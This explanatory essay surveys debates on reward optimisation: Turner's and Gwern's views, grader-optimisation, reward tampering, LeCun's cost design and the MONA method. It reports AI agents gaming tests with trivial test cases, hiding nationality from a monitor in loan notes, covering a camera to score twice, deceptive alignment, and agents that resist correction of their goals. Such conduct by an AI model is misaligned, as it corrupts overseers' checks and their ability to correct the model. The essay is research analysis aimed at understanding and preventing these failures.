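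This argument shows that training does not automatically produce reward-seeking, but reward-seeking could still be likely. If a model can earn reward during training without completing the task, as when a coding model can pass its tests by cheating, the updates favour behaviour that earns reward. Turner also acknowledges not having analysed agents that start as pretrained language models. Their pretraining text includes discussion of rewards and graders, so they may already have computations about these that training could strengthen.

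### A game searched to the end

*When is reward ever the optimization target*, an online discussion, contrasts Turner's view with that of the writer Gwern, who argues that many reinforcement learning systems do optimise reward. Gwern's main example is AlphaZero, whose network, on this view, only stores the results of a search that optimises the true reward. If the network overrates capturing pieces, a long enough search will find the games where captures lose, and training will then correct the network.

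A small game shows where each side is right. Two players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A player wins by always leaving a multiple of three. Suppose a program has learned this perfectly, and then the rule changes so that whoever takes the last counter loses. A player now wins by leaving one more than a multiple of three. The program's search uses the new rule, but its network was trained only on the old one.

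| Counters | Ten-move search | Program's choice | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Reaches the end of every game | Take 1, leaving 4 | Take 1, leaving 4 |
| 101 | Never reaches the end | Take 2, leaving 99 | Take 1, leaving 100 |

With five counters, the program adapts to the new rule at once, because every score comes from the rules and even a completely wrong network would not affect the move. With 101 counters, ten moves remove at most 20, so every score comes from a network trained on the old rule, and the program plays to win under that rule. It takes two counters, leaving 99. A good opponent will then take two more, leaving 97, and the program will be in a losing position long before its search can reach the end of the game.

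More training would fix this, because new games would produce results under the new rule. Gwern's claim is therefore true of search and training together, as long as training continues. Turner's claim is closer to the truth for decisions that depend on a trained network between updates. Most of AlphaZero's decisions in chess are like this, because its simulations usually stop long before checkmate. One commenter in the discussion describes AlphaZero as optimising a mixture of predicted and actual reward, but bases this on its predecessor AlphaGo, which played random games to the end as well as using predictions. AlphaZero dropped those games, so it relies more on prediction.

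Even a program that searches the game completely isn't a reward optimiser in Turner's sense. Under the rules, winning and earning the reward are the same event, and the program has no move that changes how the game is scored. The example shows that a planner can pursue an actual outcome, but it doesn't show that the planner would value the reward signal for its own sake.

Another reply describes how policy-gradient training could produce a network that does track its rewards. In its example, there are two levers, and only the left one pays out at first. A network with no inputs learns to pull the left lever and keeps pulling it after the payout moves to the right. A recurrent network that receives its past rewards as input can learn to change levers after perhaps five failures, with no change in its weights, but only if the payout sometimes moves during training. Whether a network follows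 the reward therefore depends on its inputs and experience as well as on the training algorithm.

### Reward and value in brain-like systems

Turner's argument excludes systems that plan with a model and a learned value function. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, focuses mainly on these systems in *Intro to brain-like AGI safety* (AGI is artificial general intelligence). He divides the brain into a *Learning Subsystem*, which includes the cortex and striatum and learns from scratch, and a *Steering Subsystem*, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem and is mostly fixed by genes. According to the summary of the theory in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, the Steering Subsystem sets the goals, priorities and reward signals that shape learning.

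Parts of the Learning Subsystem learn to predict signals a fraction of a second before they arrive. Connected in a loop with the Steering Subsystem, these predictors can learn to anticipate rewards much further ahead, similar to how a critic learns through bootstrapping. The resulting value function scores a thought before the reward arrives. If the thought of buying a cake has a high value, it persists and leads to thoughts about which shop to visit. Otherwise, another thought replaces it.

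The reward then corrects the value. In the simplest learning rule, the new value is

v + α(r − v)

where r is the reward and α is the learning rate. If the cake had a value of 8 but a reward of only 4, and α is 0.5, its value drops to 6, and after a second disappointing cake to 5. In Byrnes's account, the reward can also respond to thoughts as well as to events, so it isn't purely an outcome reward.

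If a person never tries something, their learned value for it can differ from its reward for their whole life. A commenter on *Human preferences as RL critic values* gives the example of heroin. The brain's reward circuitry would respond strongly to the drug, but the commenter has learned from other experience to avoid it, so they never receive the reward that could change this preference. Their low value for heroin is an error relative to the reward, but few people would want more feedback to correct it.

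Byrnes's account is a synthesis of neuroscience, and future AI systems may not share the brain's design. But reward and value have the separate roles he describes in any planner with a learned value function.

### When further outcomes correct a wrong goal

The delivery robot could correct its overestimate of route C by driving that route. A wrong internal goal is harder to correct if it earns full reward throughout training. More training helps only if it includes situations where the right and wrong goals lead to different results.

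Suppose that in CoinRun, where a coin is worth 10 points, an agent that runs right gets a randomly placed coin 55% of the time and an agent that looks for coins gets it 95% of the time. If the coin is always at the end, the two agents earn the same reward. If 2% of levels have a randomly placed coin, the agent that looks for coins earns an average of 0.02 × 0.40 × 10, or 0.08, more points per level. Although this difference is small, Langosco and colleagues found that placing coins randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced how often agents missed randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins spread over the last 20% of each level learned to find coins anywhere.

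A little variety in training is not always enough. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent looked for cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, the agent still relied partly on location until the region was quite large.

The correction also has to reach the part of the system that makes the decisions. Retraining only CoinRun's critic to value the coin would not redirect a policy that acts without using the critic. If a network's weights are frozen, new outcomes affect its behavior only if it takes them as input, as the recurrent network with the levers does. Ongoing selection can also be too slow. Evolution still acts on humans, but it can't revise a person's goals within their lifetime.

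Hubinger and colleagues describe a case that more training might never correct, which they call *deceptive alignment*. A mesa-optimiser could understand the base objective and pursue it during training only as a means to some other goal. It would then earn the full reward in every training situation, including the varied ones, so there would be no error for the updates to correct. The Sokoban and CoinRun networks show no sign of this. Detecting it would require either a test that the network could not distinguish from real use or a way to identify its goals from its internals. The Sokoban researchers have not yet agreed on what counts as a goal in a network with 1.29 million parameters.

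## Should a planner pursue outcomes or an evaluator's approval?

The CoinRun agents pursued a goal that nobody had chosen. If designers could choose a planner's goal, they could make it aim at a result in the world, such as a large number of diamonds, or at a high rating from an evaluator that judges how many diamonds each plan will produce. Turner argued in 2022 that making a capable planner aim at ratings is a serious mistake. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed what looks like the opposite approach, which is to reward each action according to how promising an overseer thinks it is instead of rewarding agents for long-run results.

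### Turner's argument against aiming at ratings

Turner considers a system with two parts. An *actor* proposes plans, and a *grader* rates each plan by the number of diamonds it predicts the plan will produce. If the actor aims only for the highest rating, it has no reason to prefer a plan that would produce a million diamonds over one that tricks the grader into predicting a million. Turner calls this *grader-optimisation*.

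A plan can trick the grader without breaking into its hardware. If the grader is a group of people who spend 5,000 years studying each plan, some very long plan might contain material that impairs their judgement and leads them to give it an enormous rating. If the grader is a program that counts the diamonds in a predicted future 100 years away, a plan might exploit an error in the prediction, or produce diamonds that last only until the count. Few plans do any of this, but an actor that searches for the highest rating will favour the ones that do. The optimizer's curse is strongest here because the search covers every plan the actor can represent.

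Turner also compares two children whose mother wants them to work hard. One cares about working hard, while the other cares about doing whatever his mother would rate as hard work and chooses plans by imagining her ratings. At first they behave alike. Then the second child notices that his mother, who has a crush on the gym teacher, gives slightly higher ratings to plans that involve the gym. As he gets cleverer, he finds larger flaws in her judgement and strays further from his schoolwork to exploit them. The first child can also misjudge a plan, but he has no reason to look for plans he will misjudge.

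Turner thought a more intelligent grader would not help much, and was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader that is secure against an equally intelligent actor. Turner's confidence was still about 90% if the grader was somewhat more intelligent than the actor.

Turner does not object to ordinary uses of evaluation, such as designers using a grader to reward an agent during training, or a person thinking of five things to do with a brother and picking the one that sounds most fun. After a discussion with Byrnes, Turner clarified that the term "grader-optimisation" applies only when the rating is the main or only thing the actor is optimising.

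### Is it any easier to instil the right goal?

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that instilling a goal directly runs into the same difficulty. If an AI in training holds a picture of diamonds in front of its camera, and the designers reward it because they can't tell the picture from real diamonds, they are training it to make pictures of diamonds. To prevent this, they need an evaluator that catches the trick. Shah also asked why the mother would end up with a child who values hard work rather than one who values hard challenges, enrols in increasingly hard courses and gets worse and worse grades.

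Byrnes similarly argued that if an AI's idea of a diamond differs from its programmer's, the programmer will see the AI as exploiting the difference, just as if it had fooled a grader. By the AI's own definition, it has merely found an excellent way to make diamonds. This conflict is easier to overlook because the programmer is outside the system.

Charles Foster, who defended Turner's position, answered that training can instil the wrong aim in either design, but that under grader-optimisation the actor has a reason to fool the grader even if training produces exactly the intended actor. Shah objected that this compares an imperfect grader with perfect values. He argued that if the plan also includes a grader that nobody can fool, this problem doesn't arise when the whole plan succeeds.

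Part of Turner's case still holds after these replies. An evaluator that designers use only in training has to judge only the behaviour that occurs there, while one that the finished planner tries to satisfy has to judge every plan the planner ever considers, including plans it thinks of after becoming more capable. But the smaller burden is an advantage only if the goal that forms in training stays right in new situations, and in CoinRun it did not. The exchange consisted of arguments and thought experiments, so it could not settle how often such failures would happen.

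### How much depends on where the plans come from?

A planner also needs some way to prefer one plan to another. Turner sketched a program for an agent that values diamonds. The program starts with an empty plan, generates five possible changes at a time, and predicts what each would lead to. It keeps a change if a component that responds to diamonds rates the predicted result more highly. Shah pointed out that this looks like an ordinary planner with an evaluator, since the proposed changes serve only to raise the evaluator's output.

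Byrnes distinguishes doing what feels like a good idea, which people do almost by definition, from making that good feeling the goal and looking for ways to produce it, as a hedonist does. A planner can't avoid using an evaluator in the first sense. Turner's warning is about planners that resemble the hedonist by making the evaluator's approval their goal.

Turner expects the diamond-valuing agent to be safer partly because it considers few plans and thinks about which ones to consider. The computer scientist Wei Dai objected that an agent that rules out most plans still picks the best of the rest, and that people who consider only a handful of ideas still fall for scams and cults. He also worried that an agent that searches less would lose to one that searches more. Turner answered that searching every plan wastes effort, because the agent then has to defend its judgement against the worst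 plans it can find.

The number of plans a planner compares matters less than their source. Suppose one proposal in 10,000 would fool the evaluator. A planner that compares five proposals has a 0.05% chance of encountering a misleading one. Turner's program also considers five changes at a time, but over 200 rounds it would consider 1,000, which raises the chance to about 10%. Now suppose designers train the proposal generator to get high ratings, and one proposal in ten becomes misleading. Comparing just five proposals then gives a 41% chance of encountering at least one that is misleading.

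Shah drew the same conclusion about Turner's program. Replacing the component that suggests changes with a direct search for the evaluator's highest output would expose the agent to more misleading plans. Shah attributes this to the change in which plans the agent considers, whatever its motives.

### Scoring predicted outcomes by a fixed standard

Foster suggested making the distinction precise by dividing the grader into a predictor, which predicts a plan's outcome, and a fixed standard, which scores that outcome. The actor could then aim for a real outcome that scores well by the standard, and treat the predictor's output as evidence that might be wrong. On this account, an actor that aims for a high predicted score is still a grader-optimiser.

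To test the repair, suppose a planner has four options. A world model predicts the result of each, and the standard for judging those results is a counting program that can't distinguish glass from diamond.

| Plan | Real diamonds | Predicted result, scored by the present program | Predicted future reading of the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run a diamond press | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Try an untested process | 0 | 500 | 500 |
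| Make glass beads | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| Rewrite the program | 0 | 0 | 1,000,000 |

A planner that maximises the program's future reading will rewrite the program. Changing the reward process, or the information it receives, in order to get more reward is called *reward tampering*. In 2011 the philosopher Daniel Dewey proposed a design that avoids this particular kind. Instead of predicting what a reward signal will say later, the agent applies its present standard directly to the futures it predicts. Tom Everitt and colleagues later analysed the same idea as part of their work on reward tampering. If Rₖ is the reward function in force at step k, an agent that pursues future reward signals maximises the expected value of

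Rₜ(sₜ) + Rₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁) + Rₜ₊₂(sₜ₊₂) + …

An agent that plans at time t with its current goal instead maximises the expected value of

Rₜ(sₜ) + Rₜ(sₜ₊₁) + Rₜ(sₜ₊₂) + …

The subscripts on R no longer change, so the planner gains no reward just by replacing the reward function later. In the table, the planner foresees a future with a rewritten program and no diamonds, and the present program scores that future at 0.

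The planner now chooses the untested process, which scores 500 but yields nothing. If the designers correct that prediction, the planner makes glass beads. It runs the press only after they also correct the program. So scoring predicted outcomes removes the incentive to change the standard, but the planner can still choose badly if the predictions or the standard are wrong.

Foster's version can deal with some of the prediction errors. Suppose the planner has learned that only one in ten of its very high predictions comes true, and that the others yield nothing. The untested process is then worth 50 diamonds on average, which is less than the press. Better still, the planner could run a trial at a cost of 5 diamonds and use the press if the trial fails:

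0.1 × 500 + 0.9 × 100 − 5 = 135

A planner that aims at the predicted score already has its 500, so it gains nothing from a trial. This supports Turner's claim that an agent that cares about the result will try to avoid its own mistakes. But the one-in-ten figure is also a learned estimate, and it doesn't help with the glass beads. The planner counts them as diamonds, so a trial would convince it that the plan works.

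Everitt and colleagues also distinguish tampering with a reward function from tampering with its inputs. If the standard applies to camera images, a planner with an accurate model will predict that putting a picture of diamonds in front of the camera will produce a high score. Designers can instead apply the standard to the planner's estimate of what is really in front of the camera. This works if the estimate is right, and the estimate usually comes from a trained network.

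Planning with the current goal can also give an agent a reason to prevent its designers from correcting that goal. If they intend to correct it next week, an agent that takes this into account can foresee that it will later pursue something that scores lower by its current goal. Everitt and colleagues describe a variant that plans as if its current goal will keep guiding its actions. This removes the reason to protect the goal, but the agent may start projects that it abandons once the designers make the change.

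### LeCun's fixed cost and trainable critic

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, built a fixed standard into the design for autonomous AI that he published in 2022. An actor proposes a sequence of actions, a learned world model predicts the states that would follow, and a *cost module* scores each state. The actor adjusts the actions to make the total cost as low as possible. The cost of a state s is

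C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC is the *intrinsic cost*, which the designers set and training cannot change. It might penalise damage to a robot or harm to people nearby. TC is a *trainable critic*, which predicts future intrinsic costs. The system trains the critic on stored records of past states and the intrinsic costs that followed.

LeCun's critic therefore plays the same role as the terminal value in TD-MPC2, and its errors have the same effect. If the critic underestimates a plan's later cost, the robot may choose that plan. The record of what followed can still be used to correct the critic, because the intrinsic cost has not changed.

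The effect of the intrinsic cost can change even when its formula is fixed, because its input is the state that the perception system and world model output. If these networks stop representing a person behind a door, a term that penalises harm to people will no longer count harm to that person. Designers can write a term for low battery charge directly, but for harm to people they would probably need to train a network to recognise it and then freeze that network.

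| Design | What the designers fix | What remains learned |
|---|---|---|
| Turner's diamond-valuing agent | The rewards used in training | The goal, the predictions and the choice of plans to consider |
| Current-goal planning | The rule that the present standard scores every future | The predictions, and the standard too if nobody can write it down |
| LeCun's cost module | The intrinsic cost | The perceived state, the predictions and the critic |

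### The case for supervising steps

The proposals so far all try to connect a planner more closely to real outcomes. In 2022, the research organisation Ought argued that this is the wrong direction for advanced systems. It distinguished *outcome-based* systems, which developers train on final results, from *process-based* systems, which work through steps that people understand and can supervise. Ought wanted grounds for trusting AI systems similar to those engineers had for trusting the James Webb Space Telescope. The engineers expected it to unfold correctly in space before it had ever done so, because they understood the plan and the parts.

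Ought's practical argument is that the results of some decisions, such as which long-term policy to adopt, arrive too late to train on. Its safety argument is that reward hacking becomes harder to catch as a system becomes more capable, because developers will understand fewer of the system's methods. Ought acknowledges that outcome-based training may produce more capable systems, which would put pressure on developers to use it.

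Rewarding steps doesn't avoid the problem if a trained network supplies the rewards, because, as *VeriGate* (2026) notes, a policy can learn to exploit that network's flaws. Even with rewards at every step, an agent that maximises their sum might also accept a lower reward at one step to influence how it is judged at the next.

### Rewarding foresight instead of results

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) address that incentive in *MONA*. They define *multi-step reward hacking* as an undesired strategy that earns a high return through at least two steps, each necessary but none enough alone. Their example of *single-step* hacking is a chatbot that tells users what they want to hear. Multi-step hacking can be much harder to detect, because early steps can weaken the checks on later ones.

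Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action a that maximises the immediate reward plus the expected value of everything that follows:

r(s, a) + E[v(s′)]

MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It drops the expected future value and adds an approval score:

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward, and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The approval is itself a value estimate, but unlike a critic's estimate, it comes from the overseer's predictions rather than the results of the agent's actions.

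One of the test environments shows how this changes the incentive. A language model reads a programming problem and writes test cases, which earn a reward if they are valid and correct. It then writes a program and earns a further reward if the program passes those tests. Nothing in the reward requires the tests to cover the problem well, so the model can write correct tests that all expect the same output and then pass them with a trivial program. With made-up numbers, the choice at the first step might look like this:

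| Tests | Reward now | Approval | Later reward for the program | Ordinary total | MONA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Trivial | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

Ordinary training favours the trivial tests. It would still favour them if the overseer's approval were added to the ordinary total, because the trivial tests would score 2.4 and the varied tests 2.1. MONA favours the varied tests because the easy program that comes later no longer counts towards the first choice. If the overseer saw no difference between the two sets of tests, both would score 1.5, and training wouldn't push the model towards either. MONA can therefore remove the incentive for a hack that the overseer doesn't recognise.

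An agent has a *control incentive* over a quantity if it could earn more by controlling that quantity directly. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that an ordinary agent has such an incentive over every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has one only over the current state, reward and approval. A MONA agent therefore still has a reason to mislead the overseer about its current action.

### What the experiments found

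Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three environments, two of which used Gemini 1.5 Flash in two-step tasks. In the programming task, they trained ten models with each method and checked the finished programs against separate, high-quality tests. Models trained the ordinary way earned high rewards but did badly on the separate tests, because they had learned to write trivial tests of their own. Models trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward but did much better on the separate tests.

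In the other language task, a model reviewed simulated loan applications in which the applicant's nationality affected how the loan performed. A monitor checked the model's notes for references to nationality. Ordinary training taught the model to hide the nationality in its notes and use it in the final decision, but MONA did not.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a four-by-four grid. The agent is meant to earn its reward by delivering one block, but it can use another block to cover a camera and then score twice. Agents given ordinary training blocked the camera in 91.5% of episodes and did the task as intended in 7.7%. With MONA and an ideal overseer, the figures were 0% and 99.9%.

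The researchers built a hack into each of the three environments, and the longest task was a small grid game. The results show that MONA removes the incentive it was designed to remove, but not how often such hacks would arise in real work. Farquhar and colleagues also found that agents could learn a multi-step hack despite short-sighted training if the approval depended on what the agent's actions had led to. An overseer who approves an action after seeing a high score is again rewarding the agent for the later outcome.

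The agents learned better behavior when the overseer had better foresight, though even noisy foresight could work well. The overseer can work out its approval before or during training, so the process can be slow and expensive. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the approval could come from prediction markets or whole research projects.

### What short-sighted training costs

An agent trained to seek an evaluator's approval will not learn good strategies that the evaluator fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. A player who needed an expert's approval before each move would have had no reason to learn it.

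According to *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026), rewarding steps separately avoids this loss if the actions that maximize the expected total of step rewards also lead to the best expected outcome. If a worse action has a higher expected total, the agent will take it, and if the totals are tied, it may. A MONA agent counts only the current step, so the immediate reward and the approval together must rank the right action first each time. An overseer who looks only at the latest observation can easily get this ranking wrong, because earlier evidence may change which action is best.

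Whether MONA is the better choice depends on how far designers can trust the outcome reward. Suppose an overseer approves of strategy A, which succeeds 55% of the time, while an unfamiliar strategy B earns the outcome reward 70% of the time. If B's rewards reflect real successes, choosing A as MONA does lowers the success rate by 15 percentage points. If B exploits a flaw in the reward and never achieves the goal, choosing A raises the success rate by 55 points. Training on outcomes is therefore better only if more than about 79% of strategies like B are genuine (0.55 / 0.70). In Go, all of them are, because the rules define winning exactly. For an assistant with access to a company's files, the share could be far lower, and a strategy that exploits the reward could cause harm as well as fail.

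Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, since they consider the present risks limited. They also warn that it removes only the incentive that training creates. A model might still carry out a long deception because of something it learned in pretraining.

### Can a trained network supply the approval?

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaces the ideal overseer with trained networks. One network estimated the chance that an action belonged to intended behaviour, and another estimated the chance that it belonged to a hack. The approval was the difference between the two. In the best run, the agent never hacked the reward, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of episodes.

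These were small pilot runs. The best one used 1,536 training steps, while the original experiments used about a million, so the low success rate may come mostly from too little training. The absence of hacking is also weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that can rarely deliver one block is unlikely to have learned to cover the camera and deliver two.

Heath's overseer also had to learn from examples of hacking. A program can supply these in a grid game where the researchers know the hack. MONA is meant for situations where people may be unable to recognise the hack, so the approval would have to come from a judgement about which actions seem useful. It remains unclear whether a network can learn that judgement well enough without training on results.

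### Where the two sides agree

Turner's argument is about what a finished agent pursues, while MONA changes what training rewards. Designers could accept both by rewarding the agent with an overseer's approval during training and hoping it comes to care about the task itself. Shah, who was Turner's main critic, is also *MONA*'s senior author.

Both sides expect that a capable planner searching long plans for the one that scores highest will find the flaws in an imperfect score, and neither relies on building a flawless evaluator. They also agree that approval has limits. Turner thought that an agent that seeks approval for single actions would be fairly safe with a small set of possible actions, but not if one action could be three paragraphs of text, since some text will manipulate the reader. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA can't prevent single-step hacks, and that very long or consequential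 steps are hard to evaluate.

Turner relies on the agent's own goal to keep it away from misleading plans, whereas MONA uses the overseer's understanding to limit which plans training can reinforce.

Turner's approach would gain support if researchers trained agents on real results, gave them evaluators with known flaws, and found that the agents did not exploit those flaws even with far more time to search. The agents would also have to keep the right goal in situations that training had not covered. If they learned to make the equivalent of pictures of diamonds instead of diamonds, as Shah fears, that would strengthen the case for limiting what training rewards.

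The most useful result for MONA would be an agent that is fully trained with human or learned approval, on tasks where hacks arise without the researchers' help, and comes close to the 99.9% reached with the ideal overseer. If overseers could give useful approval only after seeing results, multi-step hacks would return, which would count against MONA. Ordinary outcome training would look better than either side expects if multi-step hacks stayed rare as tasks grew from two steps to thousands.
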